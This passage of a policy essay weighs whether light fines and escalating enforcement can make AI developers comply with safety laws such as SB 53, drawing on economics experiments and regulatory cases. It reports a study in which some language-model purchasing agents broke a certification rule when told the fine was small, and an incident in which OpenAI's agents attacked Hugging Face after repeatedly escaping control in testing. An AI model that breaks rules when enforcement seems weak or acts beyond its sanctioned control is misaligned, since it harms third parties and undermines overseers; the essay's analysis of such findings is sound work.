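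The rule required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session, but the incentives behind it were always equally weak. Each player had a one in twelve chance of being inspected. An inspected player lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for every token above it. On average, players who contributed one more token got back 0.1 tokens from this scheme and 0.3 from the public good, less than the token they gave up, so they always earned the most by contributing nothing.

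Players contributed 8.3 tokens on average when the minimum was 0, 9.4 when it was 4, and 15.1 when it was 16. The minimum of 16 raised contributions by about four fifths, although nobody had voted for it and free-riding remained just as profitable.

Galbiati and Vertova found both effects that the theory predicts. The rule raised players' expectations of what the others would contribute, from 9.4 tokens under a minimum of 0 to 14.7 under the strictest rule. The experimenters also asked each player how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. The answers averaged 7.8, 10.3 and 12.6 tokens as the minimum rose. Since these questions held the others' behaviour fixed, the increase suggests that players under a stricter rule also felt a stronger duty to contribute.

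Differences in wording may explain why an imposed rule worked in Siena and not in St. Gallen. Tyran and Feld deliberately used neutral language in St. Gallen. Their instructions described a "deduction" for anyone who put fewer than 20 points into a "group account", and did not say that anyone ought to contribute. The Siena instructions stressed that the rule required a minimum from each player. Students in St. Gallen may have learned little from the fine about how they ought to behave, because the experimenters had removed nearly all the language that would have told them. The penalties also differed in structure, since a player in St. Gallen who gave 19 points paid the same fine as one who gave nothing, whereas in Siena every extra token reduced the expected penalty.

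The minimum of 4 tokens made no significant difference, probably because players with no minimum already gave about twice that. A rule that requires less than people do anyway gives them no reason to expect more of each other. SB 53 may have this weakness, since its requirements largely matched what Anthropic, at least, was already doing.

Developers also make decisions about safety repeatedly, and the effect of a rule wears off in games with many rounds. The same two economists tested this in *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*. Higher required minimums raised contributions and affected how fast they declined, but a requirement alone could not sustain cooperation. Contributions recovered temporarily when the experimenters unexpectedly raised the minimum, while lowering it did not change the decline. A legislature that relied on this effect would have to renew it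 repeatedly, and amending a law takes far longer than starting another round of a game.

Incentives too weak to deter people can still strengthen an obligation. Galbiati and Vertova (2014) found that a requirement had a sizeable effect even without incentives, and that adding weak ones helped the requirement keep contributions high. That goes against the worry that people will treat a small fine as a price, at least when the rule clearly states what it requires.

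Expectations about rivals matter less for precautions that protect only outsiders, because a developer gains nothing when its rivals take them. A sense of right conduct could still lead developers to take such precautions. *Laws and Norms* (an experiment, unrelated to Bénabou and Tirole's paper of the same name) studied people who could profit from actions that risked losses to strangers. Some participants faced liability rules enforced too weakly to deter them. The paper concluded that liability rules strengthen concern for others, and that making people pay for any harm they cause probably does more than making them pay only when the harm outweighs the benefit.

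### Coordination games and symbolic fines

Light penalties have worked better in coordination games. Tyran and Feld, whose own imposed fine failed in a dilemma, cite Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter's *Expressive Law: Framing or Equilibrium Selection?* (2001) as evidence that such a fine can bring considerable gains in coordination problems. At Brown, an imposed fine that made cooperation only just worthwhile also changed many players' behaviour. Among students who had voted against the fine, cooperation was 4 per cent when the computer withheld it and 42 per cent when the computer imposed it. Among those who had voted for it, the figures were 24 and 58 per cent.

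The type of game therefore matters at least as much as how a rule comes about. If customers or investors desert a developer that skimps on safety while its rivals invest, a modest fine from a legislature may be enough to get the whole industry to invest. If skimping is more profitable whatever rivals do, an imposed light fine can work only through developers' sense of duty.

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Switzerland, where some cantons used to require citizens to vote and imposed a symbolic fine on those who didn't. Patricia Funk found in *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007) that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished this duty. Because the fine was so small, the drop suggests that citizens had been responding to the duty itself.

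Swiss voters differ from AI developers in two ways that weaken the comparison. Voting takes little effort, so a mild sense of duty can be enough to get people to do it, but delaying a release by a week could cost a developer millions. Swiss citizens had also lived with the legal duty to vote for a long time, whereas the American AI laws are new, so Funk's result is stronger evidence that removing an old rule does harm than that a new rule would help.

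### When a developer backs a bill

Developers do not vote on the laws that bind them, but they can support them publicly, as Anthropic did with SB 53 in September 2025. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI development would continue whether or not Washington agreed on them. It also noted that the bill followed the "trust but verify" principle, which an expert group convened by the governor had recommended.

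In some respects, the students are a reasonable model for AI developers. Only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and Dal Bó and colleagues expect their findings to be most useful in small settings such as villages and firms. Tyran and Feld also cite some evidence from people with more at stake than students, in a study of 48 irrigation systems in India. Farmers who said that most of them had helped write the rules rated other farmers' compliance more highly, and their canals were in better condition. This doesn't prove that the rules made the difference, since communities that get on well may be good at both writing rules and repairing canals, but the farmers did maintain a costly shared good over time.

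A company's endorsement of a bill can reveal less about its intentions than a student's vote for the light fine did. A student who voted for the fine supported a rule requiring all 20 points, twice what most players would have had to give up in a compromise at 10. A company can choose to endorse only bills that require little of it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer intends to invest in safety, and that every developer with this intention would endorse a certain bill. An endorsement then raises the rival's estimate to 91 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.55) if one in ten of the other developers would also endorse the bill, but only to 53 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.95) if nine in ten would.

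Anthropic's support for SB 53, which required little new from the company, is closer to the second case. A rival could learn from the endorsement that Anthropic wanted public disclosure to continue, but much less about whether Anthropic would hold back a profitable model.

A company can even gain from a law that asks it for nothing new, because its competitors must then take on costs it already bears. This motive is hard to tell apart from conditional cooperation. Anthropic warned that competition could erode safety programmes without the law. A developer with a threshold above zero would give that warning, but so would a company that wanted to burden its rivals. An observer could distinguish the two motives only if the company supported a requirement it did not yet meet, such as an outside audit it had never undergone. Even then, a rich company might back an expensive rule because smaller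 competitors would be less able to afford it.

Students also decided the matter by voting, whereas a developer can only try to influence a legislature. Once SB 53 passed, it bound supporters and opponents alike. The closest parallel to the developers' situation is that of the students at Brown who knew something about the vote but played under a fine the computer had imposed. Among those who had voted for the fine, 62.5 per cent cooperated after hearing that at least two of the four had supported it, and 64 per cent after hearing that at most two had. When the players had not chosen the rule themselves, information about its support made no measurable difference. The test was imprecise, since a group with exactly two supporters could have received either message, but it gives little reason to expect that one company's endorsement will make a law more effective.

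An agreement among the developers themselves would resemble the students' vote more closely, provided each could refuse and all of them knew who had accepted. It would also have to demand something of them. Tyran and Feld caution that a group is most likely to accept a law that fits the norms it already has, and that their results don't support the hope of creating new norms by legislation. A light penalty that developers had agreed on might therefore keep them publishing safety frameworks, as several already do, but not persuade any of them to accept a long delay, which none has accepted before.

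## The case that light penalties can lower compliance

When Tyran and Feld imposed a light fine on students in St. Gallen, compliance did not change significantly. Other researchers have found that people sometimes comply less under a light penalty than under none. The usual explanation is crowding out, in which a material incentive weakens a moral or social motive.

Crowding out adds one term to the deterrence formula. Let *M* be the value that a developer places on doing what it believes is right. It then complies if

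*p* × *F* + *M* ≥ *B*.

In the three-developer game, skimping gains a developer 10 points, so a developer with an *M* of 12 complies without any fine. Suppose every violation brings a fine of 4 points, and this fine reduces the developer's *M* to 5. The fine and the remaining motive add up to only 9 points, so the developer now skimps. A fine of 14 points would more than make up for the lost motive. Repealing the fine of 4 would not help unless *M* recovered, because 5 is less than the 10 points gained by skimping. If a developer's *M* was zero from the start, there is no motive for the fine to reduce.

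A fine can weaken *M* if people see it as a price, or if it leads them to treat an ethical decision as a business one. A new penalty can also do harm without changing anyone's morals, if people take it as a sign that many others are breaking the rule.

### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes the best-known example of a fine that backfired. The researchers studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels and cancelled it twelve weeks later without explanation.

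The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | All twelve weeks of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended, but changed little at the other centres. The fine was cheap, roughly what a babysitter would have cost, since sitters in Israel charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

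One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and that once the centre charged for it, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. This does not easily explain why parents kept coming late after the centre dropped the charge, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

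The other explanation is that parents learned they had less to fear from being late, which involves no moral motive. Their contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would expel the child. This vague but serious threat had kept parents punctual until the owner announced a small fine, which revealed that she was not that strict. Cancelling the fine did not restore the threat, which would explain why lateness persisted. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

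If a fine lowers AI developers' compliance because it looks like a price, legislators could limit the harm by making clear that paying does not make the conduct acceptable. Saying so would not help if the fine lowers compliance by revealing the worst penalty developers face. A developer that had feared an order to withdraw its model might become less careful on learning that it risked only a $1 million fine.

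The study was small, and the published figures leave out a centre where the fine made no difference. An earlier draft, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (1998), lists a seventh centre with the fine, where late arrivals averaged 6.3 a week both before and during the fine. The published paper gives incomplete records as the reason for omitting two centres. If the seventh centre were included, the average would still rise from 7.8 to 14.9.

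A later attempt to reproduce the finding failed. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in online surveys and asked how they expected to behave. In the initial results, people expected to be late less when there was a fine, and moral concerns did not shift as the price explanation predicts. This weakens the case for that explanation. But the Haifa parents took about a month to settle into their new habits, and people answering a survey may be poor judges of how they would behave after weeks of paying a small fine.

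### When an ethical decision becomes a business one

In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked people to play manufacturers deciding whether to run scrubbers, which remove pollutants from factory smoke. Running a scrubber costs the manufacturer money and gives everyone cleaner air, so the choice resembles a developer's choice about a shared safety measure. In the first two of their three studies, participants cooperated less under weak surveillance and sanctions than under none.

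The second study also suggested a reason. Sanctions seemed to prompt participants to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. Someone making a business decision asks whether polluting is worth the risk of a fine, rather than whether it is right. If the fine is small and inspections are rare, that person will conclude that the risk is worth taking.

This mechanism can work where the price explanation fails. A parent who pays for being late can feel that the matter is settled. A manufacturer that pollutes and escapes inspection has paid nothing, so it can hardly claim to have bought the right to pollute, but it may still have stopped asking whether polluting is wrong. AI developers subject to safety laws are closer to the manufacturer's situation, because regulators will not detect every violation.

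Raymond and Cason (2009) found a similar framing effect in a laboratory market for emissions permits, where participants reported their own emissions under imperfect enforcement. Participants reported honestly more often than was in their financial interest, but they were less honest when the instructions presented the task as emissions trading than when the wording was neutral. This supports the idea that a commercial setting weakens honesty, although the experiment did not test whether adding a fine does so.

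Companies may treat safety as a business matter even without a fine. A Harvard Business Review article discusses Ford's decision not to fix a dangerous fault in its Pinto. Executives put dollar amounts on a redesign, on likely lawsuits and on lives, and concluded that paying off lawsuits would be cheaper. According to the article, few of them probably thought they were making an unethical choice, an example of what Tenbrunsel and Messick call "ethical fading", in which the moral question drops out of a decision. If an AI company already makes its safety decisions like this, a small fine adds one more cost to the calculation and displaces little ethical thinking.

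### New penalties as bad news

The votes for a fine in St. Gallen reassured players about one another, but a new penalty can make people doubt one another if someone who knows how they have been behaving introduces it. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011), in *Sanctions that Signal*, tested this at the University of Siena with 243 participants in groups of three.

Two players in each group chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each received the lower of the two efforts, minus 0.85 times their own. The third player made no effort but earned more when the lower effort rose. Each group played twice, and the two working players did not learn each other's effort between rounds.

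In some groups, the experimenters imposed a second-round penalty of half a point for every point by which a player's effort fell short of 170. In others, the third player saw the first-round efforts and could introduce the same penalty by giving up 4 points. A control group played the second round without a penalty.

The penalty makes effort less risky, but players still need to trust their partners. An extra point of effort costs 0.85 points and returns a full point only if the partner works at least that hard, so it is worthwhile only if the player is more than 85 per cent sure that the partner will. The penalty lowers the net cost to 0.35 points, so being more than 35 per cent sure is enough. A player who was 60 per cent sure would therefore make the extra effort under the penalty, unless introducing it cut that confidence below 35 per cent.

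When the experimenters imposed the penalty, effort rose significantly more than in the control group. When the third player chose it, players who had made little effort in the first round responded just as well, but it had no such effect on those who had made a fairly high effort. The high-effort players seem to have inferred that the third player had seen someone else slacking.

The 2011 working paper says that the signal eliminated the penalty's effect on these cooperative players. The published version, Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele's *Sanctions that signal* (2013), says only that the signal significantly reduced it. Neither version claims that cooperative players made less effort than they would have without a penalty. The experiment is therefore evidence that bad news can cancel the benefit of a light penalty, but not that such news can make the penalty harmful.

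The players may also have misread the signal. The lower effort in a group averaged 135 where the third player introduced the penalty and 138 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Cooperative players lost confidence in their partners even though the third players had not clearly targeted low-effort groups.

An AI regulator could be in the third player's position. Because incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, California may know more about violations than developers know about one another. If the state then proposed a new penalty, a careful developer might conclude that its rivals had been cutting corners. California could make that conclusion less likely by publishing how many developers had complied, if the number was high.

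Penalties can also make it harder to tell why others cooperate. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* reviews research in which sanctions undermined people's trust in one another's motives. A developer that sees a rival comply under threat of a fine cannot tell whether the rival would comply without the threat. That matters little while enforcement continues, but if enforcement lapsed, a developer that contributes only when it expects others to do so would have less reason to continue.

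### Language models as purchasing agents

The most recent test of the price effect used AI systems in place of people. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company and asked each to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental rule required suppliers to hold a certificate for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so complying cost $2,400 more.

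One version of the instructions said firmly that the rule "requires" certified suppliers and did not mention a penalty. Another added that the fine was $2,400 and that an audit was unlikely but possible. The researchers put the chance of an audit at about one in five, so the expected fine was $480, far less than the saving. They ran each version about 25 times per model. The table shows how often the models chose a certified supplier.

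| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, small fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

In Okamoto and colleagues' table, compliance clearly collapsed only in Gemma and Gemini. This does not support the statement in their introduction that information about the penalty substantially reduced compliance in all the models. Compliance did not change in five models. Llama's fall of 4 points amounts to about one trial, and chance could also account for the falls of 7 and 12 points, because each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way.

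The claim is closer to the truth when the rule is less firm. In another version, the instructions said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. Adding the small fine then cut compliance from 60 to 8 per cent in Grok, from 81 to 50 per cent in Nemotron and from 93 to 40 per cent in Kimi. Grok and Nemotron had not changed under the firm rule. GPT-OSS and Qwen still complied at least 84 per cent of the time.

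Like the Haifa experiment, this one cannot separate the effect of a fine from the effect of learning that enforcement is weak. Each version with a fine also gave the likelihood of an audit, so the models may have reacted to that instead. Compliance recovered under stronger enforcement. Under the firm rule, Gemini returned to 100 per cent compliance when the instructions described a $7,200 fine and a likely audit. Under the looser rule with the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent when the instructions added that another company had been caught and had paid.

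These results concern AI agents, not the companies that build them. The researchers told the agents to be cost-conscious, and the agents had no reputation to protect and no staff to object. Language models also learn from human writing, including arguments about fines, so results that match studies of people do not independently confirm those studies. The findings matter to a company that lets such agents handle its compliance, but they are weak evidence of how its executives would respond to SB 53.

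### Small fines that did not backfire

Light penalties have helped even when nobody voted on them in several experiments. These include Galbiati and Vertova's experiment and the part of *Sanctions that Signal* in which the experimenters imposed the penalty.

In *What Makes Law to Change Behavior?*, Romaniuc (2016) ran a public goods experiment in which some participants faced a small fine, some read a statement of what one should do, and some had both. The fine alone raised contributions, and the effect lasted. The fine and statement together also raised contributions, but the improvement faded. The statement alone did not help.

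This result counts against crowding out, which predicts that an incentive too small to deter does the most harm when it comes without a moral message. It also casts doubt on whether telling people that a fine is not a price would help. Romaniuc suggests that the moral message drew attention to the gap between what people ought to do and what others were doing, and that this discouraged conditional cooperators. Statutes nearly always include a statement of what people should do, so the version with the message, which faded, is probably the closest to a real law.

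Romaniuc's result is hard to reconcile with that of Galbiati and Vertova, who found that a requirement and a weak incentive sustained contributions better together. But in both experiments a light incentive helped, at least for a time. The participants were playing an unfamiliar game and had no established custom that a fine could disrupt, whereas the parents in Haifa already had a relationship with the teachers. This may be why crowding out appeared in the day-care centres but not in these experiments.

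### Whether AI companies have motives to lose

A light fine is most likely to backfire where people already comply for moral reasons and the fine resembles a fee. The fine in Haifa was a fixed sum on a monthly bill, with no accusation. A fine under SB 53 requires a lawsuit, so it looks more like a public accusation of wrongdoing than a bill. The daily charge for a missing registration statement in New York and Illinois is closer to a fee, but it concerns only a minor duty.

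Settlements could blur this difference. *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) describes a dispute over the American securities regulator, which often lets companies pay a penalty without admitting or denying fault. Supporters argue that this lets the regulator pursue more violators, while critics argue that it reduces fines to a cost of business. If California's attorney general settled on such terms, a developer could more easily treat the payment as the price of skimping on safety.

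Losing the stigma matters only if the fine doesn't cover all the harm. *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?* makes this point about pollution, where moral disapproval is useful because regulation is mostly inadequate. The argument is stronger for light penalties on AI developers, which by definition leave skimping on safety profitable. If such a penalty also removes the disapproval, developers have neither a financial nor a social reason to comply.

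Managers have consciences that a fine might weaken, even if companies, as deterrence theorists can argue, do not. Research on managers gives some support to both sides. *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) examines why managers act unethically or illegally. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do Stronger Laws Prevent Corporate Crime?*, the research found that tougher laws deter managers through personal mechanisms that operate even when the courts do not act, rather than through fear of the courts. Managers therefore seem to have motives that a badly designed penalty could damage, but the finding also suggests that a tough law can work through those motives instead of weakening them.

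Anthropic did most of what SB 53 requires before the law passed, so something other than the fine was motivating it. A $1 million fine would not remove a commercial motive, such as keeping customers who want a careful supplier, but it could weaken a motive that came from the convictions of the people who run the company. A legal penalty might also displace the disapproval of peers. Moral motives probably matter most in everyday decisions, such as whether a researcher reports a worrying test result. They may matter less when a board decides whether to delay a product worth billions, because the business case is already central to that discussion.

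The Haifa study's other explanation could apply even to a company with no moral motives. A developer may be careful because it does not know how the government would respond to a serious failure. If a new law makes a small fine look like the worst that can happen, the developer loses that reason to be careful. A small fine would not have this effect if the law also provided for harsher measures and developers believed the government would use them.

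## The case for light penalties with heavier ones behind them

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a company keeps breaking the rules. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. When the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. The pyramid narrows because most cases should end near the base.

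Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator that only persuades lets companies that care only about money take advantage of it, while one that punishes at once can make a willing company resentful. Since the regulator can't tell in advance which kind of company it faces, they proposed that it start by assuming goodwill and choose its next step based on how the company responds.

A regulator that can only close a company down will seldom do so, because closure also hurts staff and customers, and the company knows this. Intermediate penalties make the regulator's threats more believable because they let it raise the pressure a little at a time.

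Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed that companies write their own rules, subject to a regulator's approval, and face public penalties for breaking them. California's SB 53 follows half of this plan, in that developers write their own frameworks but no official has to approve them.

### How a small fine can deter

American pollution regulators inspected factories rarely and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet most factories complied most of the time. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain this by modelling a regulator that sorts companies into two groups. Companies in the ordinary group face few inspections and small fines or none. If an inspector catches one breaking the rules, the regulator moves it to a strict group with frequent inspections and heavier fines, and it can return only after an inspector has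 found it in compliance. A company may therefore obey the rules to stay in the ordinary group, even if the fine there is too small to deter violations by itself.

In the three-developer game, skimping gains a developer 10 points, so a fine of 4 points does not deter it. Suppose a developer that skimps also spends the next five periods under closer supervision and loses 2 points a period to staff time, extra testing and delays. It then loses 4 + 5 × 2 = 14 points in total, so skimping leaves it worse off.

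This assumes that the developer considers both detection and supervision certain, and cares about later periods as much as the present one. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| What the developer expects or values | Expected cost of skimping | Does a gain of 10 outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain detection and supervision | 14 | No |
| One chance in two of detection | 7 | Yes |
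| One chance in two that supervision follows the fine | 9 | Yes |
| Each period counts 80 per cent as much as the one before | 9.4 | Yes |

With these numbers the regulator must catch at least 71 per cent of violators (10 ÷ 14). If it catches only one in three, it can compensate by supervising those it catches for 13 periods instead of five, because (4 + 13 × 2) ÷ 3 = 10. But long supervision will not deter a developer that expects the competition to end before the supervision does.

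The penalty in the strict group must also be heavy enough to deter violations. If the fine in that group stayed at 4, a developer could skimp in every period, gaining 10 points each time and losing at most 6 to the fine and supervision combined. The regulator must therefore hold a heavier penalty in reserve, although it will rarely have to impose it if supervised companies comply. Advocates of escalation and deterrence theorists agree that a heavy penalty must exist, but disagree about whether a first violation should trigger it.

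Harrington's model suits an agency with few inspectors and thousands of factories to watch. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a government could probably supervise all of them closely from the start. This would catch more first violations, but careful developers would bear the same burden as careless ones and would no longer have the prospect of keeping lighter treatment as a reason to comply.

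### Evidence from pollution control

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). They found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds the following year. Mills that were not fined responded almost as strongly as the one that was, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious about enforcement.

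Warnings and other measures without a fine were far more common, but Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from them. This supports the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid better than its base. Warnings should have had some effect if the mills had seen them as a step towards a fine, which a defender of the pyramid might say is the only way they matter.

Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer studied escalation in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). The US Environmental Protection Agency can label a plant that breaks air pollution rules a "high priority violator", and repeat offenders face larger fines. From the plants' behaviour, they estimated that the label itself was a burden to most plants, as supervision is in Harrington's model. When they simulated enforcement without escalation, holding fines constant, the damage from pollution was 164 per cent higher.

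That figure depends on the economists' model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, because nobody has actually removed the escalating penalties. Still, the two studies used different methods and examined different kinds of pollution, and both found that plants respond to what a regulator may do later. Regulators can measure what comes out of a pipe or chimney, and most single violations do limited damage, but neither is reliably true of a developer's safety work.

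### Two industries that regulated themselves

An industry can try to handle the lower steps of enforcement itself. American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that didn't.

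In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. This is consistent with free-riding, in which a poor performer joins, shares in the programme's good name and changes little. Barnett and King found that accidents harmed rival chemical companies less once the industry regulated itself, which suggests that the good name was worth having.

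The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it cut accidents at members' plants by more than half. A likely reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, whereas its neighbours bear most of the harm from its pollution.

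Nuclear power had a regulator in the background. The operators of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's inspectors graded each plant and chief executives learned one another's grades at private meetings. A poor grade embarrassed an executive in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to him.

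Embarrassment alone did not always get plant owners to fix problems. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not solve the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board over its management, and the top executives left. INPO's criticism was more effective when backed by the government's power to close a plant.

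Responsible Care and INPO differed in more than their sanctions, so comparing them cannot prove that the regulator caused their different results. Unlike AI developers, most nuclear operators could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, because they sold electricity in separate territories. But the cases suggest that peer pressure works better when a government backs it. The White House accord, which no regulator can enforce, resembles Responsible Care more than INPO.

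### The steps against AI developers so far

The European Union has most of an enforcement pyramid in place. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some asked about the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Companies that had talked informally therefore avoided these requests, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend.

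If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in Europe. The Commission can also fine a developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers, so even the lowest formal step is backed by a penalty. Businesses that build on a developer's model have a right to complain to the office, which can open an inquiry based on a well-supported complaint.

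*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement in an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. They want the remaining enforcement steps to follow the requests for information, up to fines and removal from the market.

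After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times, as Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

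The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the SB 53 violation of departing from one's own framework. Press reports of the lawsuit mention no earlier penalty under SB 53.

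Under the older laws, courts can do more than impose fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted a violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

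Giving up profits is a light penalty on its own. A developer that loses exactly what it gained by skimping on safety is no worse off than if it had complied, and if the state catches only some violators, skimping is still profitable on average. The orders to change practices could be a heavier penalty for OpenAI, because they would restrict how it builds and tests future models.

Such an order could also affect OpenAI's rivals, as a fine on one paper mill affected others. Myrow suggests it would show them that at least one state is paying attention. She also quotes Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who thinks the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

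Private groups have tried to start the process themselves. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked for a tougher version of the law it had once opposed. The company may have feared harsher measures later, but it may instead have been embarrassed by the attack or wanted its rivals to face the same rules.

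### Broken promises as deception

A regulator can sometimes punish a developer for breaking a promise that no safety law required it to make. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

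The FTC has often applied this rule to broken privacy promises, and its settlement with Facebook shows how escalation can work. In 2012 the FTC completed a settlement over claims that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. Facebook paid no fine but agreed to outside privacy audits for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. As in Harrington's model, the first offence brought supervision, and the heavy penalty came for misconduct under supervision.

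A safety pledge could lead to the same sequence, but only if it is specific enough to be proven false. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and quoted the company's claim to advance "safe and beneficial" AI. A company can defend wording that vague almost whatever it does, but investigators can check a factual claim, such as a statement that it tests models in isolation under constant monitoring.

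Materiality is harder to show. A customer who pays for a chatbot may not care how the company tests unreleased models, and Hugging Face was harmed by an attack rather than a misleading advertisement. A business choosing a secure supplier probably does care, so the FTC would have a better case if a developer had used the promise to win contracts.

California's lawsuit relies partly on this argument, because Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued over ChatGPT in June 2026 under its own law against deceptive practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The FTC has also opened an industry-wide investigation, though Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

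Even if the courts accept the argument, they could use it to punish a developer only for acting contrary to its own statements, so a developer that promised nothing would face no penalty under it. Strict enforcement could therefore lead cautious lawyers to replace firm promises with statements of hope, and rivals would then learn less about what each developer intends to do. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but it does not require them to promise much in it.

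### Whether developers believe in the later steps

In the worked example, a developer that is certain to pay the fine of 4 complies only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that supervision will follow (4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10). If it thinks the chance is lower, the later steps do not deter it, even if the law describes them in detail.

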